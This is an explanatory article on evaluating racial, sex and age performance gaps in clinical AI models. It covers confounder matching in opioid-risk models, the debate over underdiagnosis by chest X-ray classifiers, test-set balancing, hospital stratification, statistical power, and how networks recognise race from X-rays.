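If the model also uses group membership and is as good as possible, it will correctly predict 50% and 30% for the patients in severe pain, but the AUCs will still be 0.74 and 0.66. According to the table, the risk score now explains the gap. This is true in the sense that the groups have different distributions of risk and the predictions are correct in both. But the score includes the effect of the missing doctors, and the evaluator could not detect their influence from the calculation.

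Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to two census tasks, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained much of the performance gaps when a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, knowing a person's group also improved the predictions for nearly every group. The inputs therefore lacked something that affects insurance and differed between the groups, but the test cannot identify what it was.

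The same reasoning applies to the first opioid model. If the model ignores race and patients were well matched on its predictors, any real difference in AUC that remained after matching would have to come from a different relationship between predictors and outcome in the two races. But the confidence intervals are so wide that there may be no real difference left.

### How control for inputs can excuse a poor model

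A zero result can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose patients have either a common or a rare type of medical record, and a good model could classify 80% of either type correctly. The actual model was trained on few rare records, and it classifies 80% of common records correctly but only 55% of rare ones. Rare records make up 10% of one group and 60% of another, so the model's accuracy is 77.5% in the first group and 65% in the second.

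Controlling for the type of record removes the 12.5-point gap, because the model is equally bad at rare records in both groups. The gap therefore counts as purely a composition effect, but it also reflects a fault in the model. Developers could fix that fault by collecting more rare records, which would mostly benefit patients in the second group. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this case. Their theory mostly concerns the best possible model, and a real one may be far from it.

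Comparing patients with the same risk score has a similar weakness. This test checks whether the outcome is equally common in each group at a given score. If the outcome affects 20% of both groups, a model that gives everyone a score of 20% passes, even though it is useless for telling patients apart.

An evaluator can guard against this by training the best model they can for each group and checking how much it improves on the existing one, as in the oracle comparison that Blaas and colleagues proposed. The second opioid model would be a good candidate for this check because its AUC of 0.59 in White patients is not much better than guessing. The evaluator cannot tell from matching whether those patients are hard to rank or the model is bad at ranking them.

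### Matching on the consequences of race

Medical records partly reflect the care people could get. *KAISEN* lists access to services, neighbourhood conditions and previous treatment among the things records capture indirectly. Comorbidity, the presence of other illnesses, can therefore be a mediator between race and the model's performance, like disease stage in the earlier causal graph.

In that case, the unmatched gap of 0.066 is closer to the total effect of race on the AUC, and the matched gap of 0.04 or 0.05 excludes the part of that effect that acts through the matched variables.

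Matching on recorded comorbidity can also make the groups less alike. Suppose doctors have diagnosed four in every five chronic conditions in White patients but only half of those in Black patients. A White patient with four recorded conditions would actually have five, while a Black patient with four recorded conditions would have eight. Pairing them because their records match would introduce a difference in health between the groups.

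Ladhania and colleagues suggest that when matching closes a gap, evaluators should consider "upstream bias", meaning unfairness that enters the data before anyone trains a model. This is a reasonable prompt for further work, but a gap that closes after matching is weak evidence of bias on its own. Black patients in the study had a median age of 48, compared with 56 for White patients, so matching on age could narrow the gap even if every patient had received equally good care. Ladhania and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with upstream influences but do not prove them.

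They recommend that anyone who reports the AUC separately by group add a matched analysis, but several would be more informative. An evaluator could match first on age and gender, which medical care does not affect, then add pain and comorbidity, and report the gap at each step. The change at the second step would indicate how much of the gap is associated with variables that access to care may have shaped, although the result would depend on the order of the steps. The Michigan test data probably contained fewer than 300 Black patients, too few to estimate such small changes reliably.

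## The dispute over underdiagnosis by chest X-ray models

The opioid models in the Michigan study seemed to favour Black patients, whereas chest X-ray models seem to disadvantage them. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that such models more often classified ill patients as healthy if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid. Critics who trained models on the same data found similar differences between racial groups but interpreted them differently.

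### How the 2021 study measured underdiagnosis

The study used three public collections of X-rays. MIMIC-CXR has 371,858 images from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert has 223,648 from Stanford Hospital, and ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which admits people because its researchers are studying their illness. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained one neural network on each collection and another on all three combined. Their AUCs, averaged over all labels, ranged from 0.81 to 0.86.

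Software had produced the labels by searching radiologists' reports for a list of diseases. An image counted as "no finding" if the software had marked none of the diseases as definitely present. A patient whose report mentioned only a possible pneumonia therefore counted as healthy in the study.

The model predicts "no finding", so a positive result means that it calls the patient healthy, the reverse of the usual meaning. A false positive is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy, and the false positive rate is the share of ill patients it misses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call this the *underdiagnosis rate*. Sensitivity for "no finding" is the share of healthy patients whom the model calls healthy. The same threshold applied to all patients.

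In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the underdiagnosis rate was higher in women than in men and highest in young people. Only MIMIC-CXR included race and insurance, and only for patients who had been in intensive care, which left out about 100,000 images. Patients who belonged to two of the affected groups often had even higher rates. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. In the NIH data, by contrast, the rates were highest in men and in people over 80.

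Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked whether the model was simply less accurate in some groups. Random errors would raise both the share of ill patients called healthy and the share of healthy patients called ill. In nearly every comparison, the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, which the researchers took as evidence of selective underdiagnosis.

This pattern makes random error an unlikely explanation. But a shared threshold produces the same pattern whenever one group's scores are generally higher, as in the earlier example of a model that predicted every patient's risk exactly. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, found signs of such a shift in MIMIC-CXR. The model missed disease more often in Black patients than in White patients, but it also wrongly flagged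 healthy Black patients less often than healthy White patients. Neither its AUC nor its calibration differed significantly between the two groups.

More recent models show similar differences. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports significant race differences in the false positive rate for all 117 chest X-ray models, but in AUC for only 40. However, these comparisons pool patients from different hospitals. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

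### Age, prevalence and the labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that at least three differences between the groups could produce the 2021 results. The groups differ in characteristics such as age (*population shift*) and in how common each disease is (*prevalence shift*). Doctors may also have overlooked disease more often in some groups, which would make more of those groups' labels wrong (*annotation shift*). In CheXpert, for example, "no finding" applied to 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% of White women and 21% of Black women under 40.

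The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers can reweight the training data or adjust thresholds if only the mix of patients changes, because the same signs on an image still indicate the same disease. If doctors have recorded the same signs as disease in one group and as "no finding" in another, the images need new labels.

A difference in prevalence can't change the underdiagnosis rate by itself, because the rate counts only ill patients. If ill patients looked alike in every group, a group with few of them would have the same rate as a group with many. The ill patients must also differ in some way that affects the model. Age is an obvious candidate. Let r(a) be the share of ill patients of age a whom the model calls healthy. If the model treats patients of the same age alike, the rate in group g is

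underdiagnosis rate = Σₐ P(a | ill, g) r(a)

Suppose the model labels 40% of ill patients under 40 as healthy, and 15% of older ones, regardless of race. If 20% of ill White patients and 40% of ill Black patients are under 40, the model will miss illness in 20% of ill White patients and 25% of ill Black patients. The five-point gap is due entirely to the difference in age between the two groups.

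A model might miss more disease in the young because they have different diseases. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that 29.8% of MIMIC-CXR images from people aged 60 or over show a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 17.2% of images from younger people. The 2021 study found that the patients its model missed were less likely than other ill patients to have an effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion. The model may also have learned to recognise a young person's chest and use youth as a predictor of health.

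The other main objection of Bernhardt and colleagues is that any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random. For example, if a group had 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients, and doctors missed the disease in 200 of the ill, the reports would list 800 people as ill and 1,200 as healthy.

| Model | Ill patients it really misses | Underdiagnosis rate according to the reports | Share of "healthy" patients called healthy, according to the reports |
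|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Repeats the doctors' errors | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Repeats them and misses 100 more ill patients | 30% | 12.5% | 100% |

When models are scored against doctors' reports, a perfect model appears to raise too many false alarms, and a model can get a perfect score by copying the doctors. An evaluator with only the reports cannot tell how many ill patients a model misses.

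But the last row also supports Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who suspected that their models amplified existing bias by missing the patients doctors miss and others as well. Such a model would have a high underdiagnosis rate and few false alarms, as theirs did, and the harm would be greater than the reports indicate. Biased labels therefore make the 2021 finding hard to interpret rather than exaggerated, because a group of younger patients could produce the same 12.5%.

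Some label errors come from the labelling software rather than from doctors' judgment. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues cite tests of the software against radiologists, in which its F1 score for "no finding" was 77% on CheXpert and 54% on MIMIC-CXR. (The F1 score combines the share of the software's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, mention one known cause of such errors. When a radiologist wrote "no change from previous" about a patient who was already ill, the software could record "no finding".

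### The case for equal underdiagnosis rates

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated much of this in their 2021 paper. They wrote that their labels came from clinical records and might contain the same bias as the care itself. They expected similar results from other algorithms because the disparities probably originated in the data. They also accepted that disease was more common in some groups, but argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal anyway. If a model misses more illness in Black patients because fewer of them are ill, the patients it misses still go without treatment.

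Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had practical objections to setting a separate threshold for each group, which Bernhardt and colleagues consider a reasonable remedy. The number of thresholds grows quickly when groups combine race, sex, age and insurance, and many combinations contain too few patients to set one accurately. Race is also partly a social category with unclear boundaries. Separate thresholds could easily equalise underdiagnosis rates, but the groups might then have very different false alarm rates. Equalising both rates could require deliberately making the model worse for some patients.

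Both sides therefore attribute the differences largely to the data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define bias as a difference in performance, so they count a gap in missed disease as bias whatever its cause. Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the models are fair, but they object that this definition does not identify a cause and so does not help developers find a remedy.

In the MIMIC-CXR sample that Glocker, Bernhardt and Jones later studied, software had labelled 38% of the images of Black patients "no finding", compared with 29% for White patients. The data cannot show whether the Black patients were healthier (a prevalence shift) or doctors overlooked more of their illnesses (an annotation shift).

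### Balancing the test set

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested how much of the racial gap came from recorded differences between the patients. They used 127,118 CheXpert images and 183,207 MIMIC-CXR images from patients who identified as White, Asian or Black. Black patients were on average eight years younger than White patients in CheXpert and five years younger in MIMIC-CXR.

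For each collection, Glocker and colleagues trained a network and set its threshold to give a 20% false positive rate across all patients. They then built a second test set by sampling images from the original with replacement, at rates chosen to make the three racial groups equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence.

The results for "no finding" were as follows. The false positive rate is again the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy.

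| Test set | Measure | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, balanced | False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CheXpert, original | Sensitivity | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| CheXpert, balanced | Sensitivity | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | False positive rate | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, balanced | False positive rate | 20% | 19% | 21% |
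| MIMIC-CXR, original | Sensitivity | 75% | 74% | 80% |
| MIMIC-CXR, balanced | Sensitivity | 74% | 73% | 77% |

Balancing removed the three-point gap in missed disease between Black and White patients in CheXpert and reduced the gap in MIMIC-CXR from six points to one, with little change in AUC. The smaller gaps are good evidence that differences in recorded characteristics produced most of the racial gap for this label. Because Glocker and colleagues balanced age and prevalence together, their result doesn't show how much each contributed. Age probably accounted for much of the reduction, since changing only the ratio of ill to healthy patients would not change the underdiagnosis rate.

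The balanced results look more precise than they are. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in Black patients on CheXpert narrowed from 80–88% to 80–82%, but the original test set had only 312 "no finding" images of Black patients, and drawing the same images repeatedly adds no information. The threshold also seems to have changed, because the three groups' false positive rates average 20% in each balanced set. Changing the threshold shifts each group's rates, so comparing the groups with each other is more informative than comparing one group before and after balancing.

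The experiment provides little evidence about underdiagnosis of women because Glocker and colleagues balanced the racial groups, not the sexes. In MIMIC-CXR, the model missed 21% of ill women and 19% of ill men both before and after balancing.

For pleural effusion, the racial gap remained. Sensitivity here is the share of effusions that the model detects.

| Test set | Measure | White | Asian | Black |
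|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | Sensitivity | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| CheXpert, balanced | Sensitivity | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| CheXpert, original | False positive rate | 21% | 19% | 16% |
| CheXpert, balanced | False positive rate | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | Sensitivity | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| MIMIC-CXR, balanced | Sensitivity | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | False positive rate | 22% | 20% | 15% |
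| MIMIC-CXR, balanced | False positive rate | 22% | 22% | 16% |

In the balanced CheXpert set, the model still missed 28% of effusions in Black patients and 22% in White patients. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models really are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, since the AUC after balancing was 0.85 in Black patients and 0.87 in White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was slightly higher in Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), so the lower sensitivity there looks more like a shift in the scores than a weaker ability to detect effusion.

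### Exchanging the training sets

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's patients. If the gap came from something peculiar to one training set, a model trained elsewhere should not reproduce it. The underdiagnosis rate for Black patients exceeded the rate for White patients by the following amounts:

| | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CheXpert | 3 points | 6 points |
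| Trained on MIMIC-CXR | 3 points | 6 points |

The gap depended on the test set, not the training set, even though the exchange made the models less accurate overall. The lower sensitivity for effusion in Black patients also persisted. Glocker and colleagues infer that the composition of the test sets, rather than bias in the models, may cause the disparities.

The table supports that inference for the difference between the columns, but a fault that both models share could still account for the three points that appear everywhere. The same software labelled both training sets, more than three quarters of the images in each come from White patients, and the Black patients in each are younger. If doctors at both hospitals overlooked more disease in Black patients, both models could have learned to do the same. Even the extra three points in MIMIC-CXR might arise because a shared fault shows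 up more often in its patients.

The test labels also stay the same when the training set changes. If the reports in MIMIC-CXR were less accurate for Black patients, the errors would affect the results of every model tested on that dataset. A stronger experiment would use a training set in which Black patients were older than White patients, with labels that did not depend on the original reports.

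Weng and colleagues performed a similar exchange between CheXpert and the NIH collection, which were labelled by different software. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, large gaps between men and women appeared only when they tested on the NIH data, whichever collection they had used for training. To test whether breast tissue obscuring women's lungs caused the gaps, they cropped out the lower two fifths of each image, but this did not close them. They attribute the gaps to unknown factors specific to each dataset, which could include label errors, image quality and the mix of patients.

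A study by some of the 2021 authors also shows that the measured gap depends on the test set. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a "no finding" model on CheXpert and found almost no difference in underdiagnosis between women and men on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the same model's underdiagnosis rate was 3.2 percentage points higher in women than in men.

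But other results from the same study show that the model also affects underdiagnosis gaps. The researchers trained many networks on MIMIC-CXR and measured how easily a patient's age could be predicted from each network's internal features. Networks whose features made age easier to predict tended to have larger age gaps in underdiagnosis (a correlation of 0.82). Some training methods nearly eliminated such gaps with little loss of AUC, although fairer models tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

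These results are compatible with a composition effect, which a flaw in the model can partly cause, as in the earlier example of rare medical records. If a model relies heavily on signs of youth, the share of ill patients it misses, r(a), falls steeply with age, so a given age difference between Black and White patients produces a larger racial gap.

### What balancing left free to differ

Glocker and colleagues' balanced groups could still differ in ways that age and disease prevalence do not capture. Severity is an important example because the labels record whether an effusion is present but not how large it is. Suppose a model detects 90% of large effusions and 60% of small ones in every group. If 60% of the effusions in White patients and 40% of those in Black patients are large, its sensitivity is 78% in White patients and 72% in Black patients. These figures match the sensitivities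 in the balanced CheXpert set, so a moderate difference in effusion size could explain the entire remaining gap.

It could not explain the false positive rates of 21% and 18%, because these concern people without an effusion. Something else would have to differ among those people, such as how many have another condition that looks like an effusion on an X-ray. Alternatively, the model may give Black patients lower scores whether or not they have an effusion, which would lower both their true positive rate and their false positive rate.

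Researchers who examined MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a third collection from Emory University found that differences in age and in the type and size of the pathology contributed to poorer performance across racial groups in all three. Balancing age, as Glocker and colleagues did, would address only part of this. There may also be other causes, since the researchers did not show that these differences explain the whole gap.

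The reason for the scan is another possible confounder. An effusion is probably larger in a person who arrives struggling to breathe than in one who has an X-ray before routine surgery. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper from the group behind the 2021 study, notes that MIMIC-CXR came from an emergency department, CheXpert contains more patients referred for specialist care, and the NIH hospital treats more complicated cases. Patients within a hospital can differ in the same way. *RadDiff* (2026) used an AI system to describe differences between X-rays from White and Asian patients and found mainly differences in procedure and context rather than anatomy.

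Glocker and colleagues did not balance severity or the reason for the scan. MIMIC-CXR includes the radiologists' reports, which often mention the size of an effusion or why a doctor ordered the X-ray. An evaluator could extract this information and balance it too, although the descriptions would be incomplete and the extraction would introduce errors.

Label error is harder to deal with because the reports themselves may be wrong. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues asked a radiologist to read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding". This check can reveal the software's mistakes, but not disease that the original radiologist failed to mention. Finding those cases requires a second reading of the images, or a later scan or diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that resampling cannot correct label errors. If doctors had overlooked disease more often in Black patients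 of every age, the balanced test set would still contain those mistakes.

### Harm does not depend on the cause

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a model misses 20% of ill White patients and 25% of ill Black patients, and that the gap exists only because the Black patients are younger. A hospital that uses the model to decide whom a doctor sees first would give low priority to 200 of every 1,000 ill White patients and 250 of every 1,000 ill Black patients. Balancing the ages in a test set would remove the gap from the results, but the extra 50 of every 1,000 ill Black patients at the hospital would still wait. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are right on this point, and Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the consequences for patients could be equally bad whatever the cause.

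The harm from the delay depends on what the model missed. A small effusion may be able to wait, but a disproportionate share of the patients missed in the 2021 study had lung lesions, some of which could be cancer.

Which group the model serves worse also depends on the measure. For example, if 300 of 1,000 people under 40 are ill, and 700 of 1,000 older people are, the model misses 40% of the ill younger people and 15% of the ill older ones, as before. If it also correctly clears 90% of the healthy younger people and 70% of the healthy older ones, it declares 750 younger people healthy, of whom 120 (16%) are ill, and 315 older people healthy, of whom 105 (33%) are ill. The model is more likely to miss an ill person if they are young, but its "no finding" results are less reliable for older people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal in their data, where the share of "no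 finding" results that were wrong tended to be lower for women and younger people.

The cause matters when a hospital tries to reduce the harm. If age explains the racial gap, the model misses disease equally often in Black and White patients of the same age. A separate threshold for Black patients would then be a poor remedy, because it would produce more false alarms among older Black patients and do nothing for young White patients.

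## Chest X-ray models compared within one hospital

Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to make the racial groups more alike. A simpler approach is *stratification*, in which the evaluator divides patients by a recorded variable, such as hospital, and compares the groups within each division. *FRAME* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), since revised and renamed *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, did this for 117 chest X-ray models. With the hospitals pooled, AUC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 of the models. Within a single hospital, AUC did not differ significantly in any of them, but many still had different false positive rates between racial groups.

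### Race groups from different hospitals

The X-rays came from six collections, but only MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford include race. The test data from these two hospitals cover 10,972 White, 2,082 Black, 1,407 Asian and 552 Hispanic or Latino patients. All 552 Hispanic or Latino patients are from Boston, because the Stanford data record ethnicity in a separate field that the study did not use. A pooled comparison of Hispanic or Latino patients with White patients is therefore partly a comparison of Boston with Stanford.

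Suppose a model raises a false alarm for 30% of patients without a disease in Boston and 15% in Stanford, whatever their race. If half the White patients come from each hospital and all the Hispanic patients come from Boston, the false positive rate is 22.5% in White patients and 30% in Hispanic patients. This 7.5-point gap is a composition effect. The data include each patient's hospital, so the evaluator only has to compare patients within each hospital to account for it.

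Pooling can distort the AUC too, because some pairs then include patients from different hospitals. For example, a model might rank 80% of pairs correctly within each hospital but give everyone in Boston somewhat higher scores. It might then rank 92% of pairs correctly when the patient with the disease is in Boston and the one without it is at Stanford, but only 61% when the hospitals are reversed. If White patients with and without the disease are split evenly between the hospitals, their AUC is the average of 80%, 80%, 92% and 61%, or about 0.78, compared with 0.80 for Hispanic patients.

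The first version of the paper contained a more extreme case. It compared five groups. One of them, "Other", had 68,521 test images, and 52,038 of those came from the four collections that don't record race, including collections from Spain and Vietnam. The AUC gap between the groups was larger than chance would explain in 79 of 130 comparisons, but any comparison with "Other" was largely a comparison between hospitals. The current version leaves that group out.

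### How the study compared the models

An *encoder* is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Lotfinia and colleagues took 13 publicly available encoders and trained a simple classifier on the features to recognise each condition. Pairing nine of the encoders with each of 13 chest X-ray findings, such as pneumonia and pleural effusion, gave 117 models. Another 16 models classified skin lesions or retinal images, for a total of 133. They used 702,206 images, of which 650,207 were chest X-rays.

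Many patients had several X-rays. The Boston test set, for example, has 44,636 images of 11,179 patients. If a model mistakes an old scar for a tumour, it will probably do so in every X-ray of that patient, so ten images of one person contain less information than images of ten people. To allow for this, Lotfinia and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of patients, keeping all of each patient's images together, and measured how much the results varied.

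The gap expected by chance in the false positive rate was typically 2.1 times as large as the gap calculated by treating every image as independent. For the AUC, it was 1.15 times as large.

Lotfinia and colleagues also estimated how much of the published gaps could be due to chance. In the 2021 study of chest X-ray models, the underdiagnosis rate differed by 12.2 points across groups defined by sex and race (Black or White). Chance would produce a gap of about 1.7 points if every image were independent, or about 3.6 points after the adjustment for repeated images. The 2021 gap is therefore much too large to be due to chance, but this comparison does not identify its cause.

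The study also corrected for the number of tests. If 117 models all treated the groups equally, about six would still show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The correction limits the expected share of such false discoveries among the significant results to 5%.

### Equal ranking with unequal false alarms

The models in this study predict diseases rather than "no finding", so a false positive is a false alarm. In one hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the 117 models, with a median gap of 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease. In the other hospital, the rate differed significantly in 54 models, with a median gap of 6.

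Each gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Such a gap tends to grow with the number of groups. The Boston data have four race groups and the Stanford data have three, so some of the contrast between the hospitals may come from this difference.

A model can have the same AUC in two groups but very different false positive rates. For example, suppose the scores in group 1 follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for patients without the disease and 1.5 for patients with it. In group 2, every score is 0.4 higher. Both groups use a threshold of 0.9.

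| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 18% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 73% | 84% |

Adding the same amount to every score in a group does not change the order of the scores, so the group's AUC stays the same. But it moves some scores across the threshold, and a fairly small shift can produce a gap of 12 or 13 points.

Other studies show the same contrast. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed published comparisons of medical imaging models, in which 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate were significant, but only 1 of 34 differences in AUC was. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that groups with a higher false positive rate tended to have a lower false negative rate, the pattern a shift in scores would produce.

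A shift in scores between groups can be accurate. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found that the frequency of some findings in the Boston data differed by up to 20 percentage points between race groups. In a group where a disease is more common, people without it may also have more of its risk factors, and an accurate model would then give them higher scores. An evaluator can check this by comparing how common the disease is in each group among patients with the same score. If it is equally common, the higher scores reflect higher recorded risk. If it is less common in the group with more false alarms, the model overestimates that group's risk, provided the labels are right.

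### Why a non-significant AUC difference does not show equality

The smallest race groups contain few examples of the rarer findings. Even with the hospitals pooled, one race group had only 34 test images with a fracture. If such a group also had 340 images without a fracture and the model's AUC were 0.80, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.047 by the standard formula, or 0.054 after allowing for repeated images of the same patients. If the true AUC in this group were 0.05 lower than in a much larger group, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. Correcting for multiple tests would reduce the chance of detection further.

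The false positive rate is no easier to estimate in this example. With 340 images and a rate of 30%, the standard error is 2.5 points, or about 5.3 after the same kind of adjustment. A 12-point gap is more than twice that, so the study could often detect it. An AUC gap would have to be about as large, such as 0.80 against 0.68, to be detected as often. The lack of significant AUC differences is therefore evidence against very large gaps for rare findings, but the study could easily have missed modest ones.

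Results for common findings are more informative. When the hospitals are pooled, every race group has at least 392 test images showing an enlarged heart. With that many images and a similar number without the finding, the standard error would be about 0.02, and a gap of 0.05 would usually be detectable. To argue that a model performs equally well in two groups, an evaluator should choose the largest difference that would be unimportant, perhaps 0.03, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction.

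The fall from 40 significant AUC differences to none may be partly due to the smaller groups, as with matching in the opioid study. The size of the gaps before and after the split is therefore better evidence than the number of significant differences.

Kim and colleagues seem to contradict the finding for Boston. They tested nine encoders on MIMIC-CXR alone and found an average AUC gap of 0.069 between the best and worst of four race groups. They call the gap robust because its confidence interval, 0.027 to 0.183, excludes zero. But the gap between the best and worst groups can't be negative, and it is almost always positive even when a model works equally well in every group. If each group's AUC had a standard error of 0.03, the expected gap would be about 0.06 with no true differences. Averaged over models and findings, the four groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. Kim and colleagues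 acknowledge that uncertainty in the smaller groups contributes to the gap.

Their results at a threshold agree better with those of Lotfinia and colleagues. The gaps in false positive rate were 14 to 17 points for age and race.

The AUC differences between the sexes were small. In the first version of Lotfinia and colleagues' paper, which pooled the hospitals, the median gap between women and men was 0.009, about twice what chance would produce. The median gap between age bands was 0.066, almost five times the chance value.

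### The same pattern in many encoders

Lotfinia and colleagues tested another 299 chest X-ray models, which used 22 encoders they had trained on Boston images and one untrained encoder with random weights. Differences in false positive rate between race groups persisted across these very different encoders.

The random encoder has not learned anything about disease or race from earlier images, so a gap in its results cannot come from biased training of the encoder. The gap must come from something the models share, such as the patients, the images, the labels or how the classifiers on top of the encoders were fitted. Those classifiers learned from the hospitals' own labels, and even random features preserve some information about brightness and shape. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a real difference between patients from a fault in the labels that every classifier learned.

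The encoder's training method affected the size of the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues compared encoders trained to match images with radiologists' reports, to predict disease labels, or to recognise altered copies of the same image. Switching methods changed the race gap in the false positive rate by a median of 4.1 points, while repeating the same training with different random starting conditions changed it by a median of only 1.3 points. Training on reports gave the smaller gap in 51 of the 54 significant comparisons that included it.

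The racial mix of the encoder's training images had no consistent effect. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained the encoder on equal numbers of images from each race category, the gap changed significantly in 15 of 78 comparisons, growing in 7 and shrinking in 8. Removing words about race, sex and age from the reports, or adding a sentence that stated them, produced no significant change. These results count against the simple explanation that the encoder had seen too few Black, Asian or Hispanic patients. The classifiers may still have seen too few, since their training data weren't balanced. The balanced training sets were also much smaller.

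### How models recognise race from an X-ray

Another possible cause is that a model recognises a patient's race and changes its prediction accordingly. Neural networks can identify self-reported race from X-rays very accurately, and Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested whether ordinary confounders could explain this. They asked how well each confounder predicted race by itself:

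| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels, Boston | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Disease labels, Stanford | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Breast density (compared with 0.81 for the mammogram) | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

Gichoya and colleagues also removed the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, and the networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95. Performance was similar across sexes and ages, and it stayed high in models trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment.

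These tests make it unlikely that any one of the listed variables explains race recognition. But they do not cover disease severity or the reason for the scan. Gichoya and colleagues also assumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients the same way regardless of race.

Lotter questioned that assumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), which examined how hospitals take and process the images. One important factor is the *view*, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. For a posteroanterior (PA) image, the X-rays enter through the back, and the patient usually stands with their chest against the detector. For an anteroposterior (AP) image, the X-rays enter through the front, often because the patient is in bed and is imaged with a portable machine. The heart looks larger in an AP image because it is further from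 the detector.

Lotter found that the view and the processing of the image affected a network's predictions of race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes technical parameters such as the view as major contributors to race recognition. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays than another, a network can use signs of a bedside X-ray as a clue to race. It can also give the two groups different disease scores without detecting any physical difference between them.

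### A threshold for each view

Lotter then set a separate threshold for each view, without using the patient's race, and the racial gap in underdiagnosis shrank. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model misses 30% of ill patients on PA images and 10% on AP images, in every racial group. If half the ill Black patients and 30% of the ill White patients have PA images, the model misses illness in 20% of the Black patients and 16% of the White patients. If an evaluator adjusted the two thresholds so that the model missed 17% of ill patients in each view, it would miss 17% in both racial groups.

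This remedy avoids some of the problems with separate thresholds for racial groups, because the hospital knows the view of every image and doesn't need to assign anyone to a racial category. But it also changes the false alarm rate in each view, so helping ill patients with PA images means more false alarms for healthy patients with PA images.

The smaller gap does not show that the X-ray machine's position caused the original one. The view is closely associated with the patient's condition and may reflect how severe the disease is, according to *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026). In the Boston data that Kim and colleagues used, 60.5% of the images were portable AP X-rays. Patients too ill to stand may have larger effusions or more tubes and wires on the image, which could make their illness easier to detect. A separate threshold for each view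 would correct for the effect of either the machine's position or the patient's condition.

The view can also be a mediator if one group has poorer access to outpatient clinics, so that more of its members reach the hospital in an emergency and have bedside X-rays.

### Removing information about race

Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove the information about race instead. They trained a disease model on Boston X-rays, using only frontal views and one image per patient. Its features predicted race with an AUC of just 0.64. They then hid everything outside the lungs and tested the model on Stanford images. The AUC for predicting race fell from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average AUC gap between races stayed at about 0.08, and the model became worse at detecting disease. Cropping the image to a box around the lungs worked better, lowering the AUC for predicting race to 0.59 and the gap to 0.07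 with almost no loss in disease detection.

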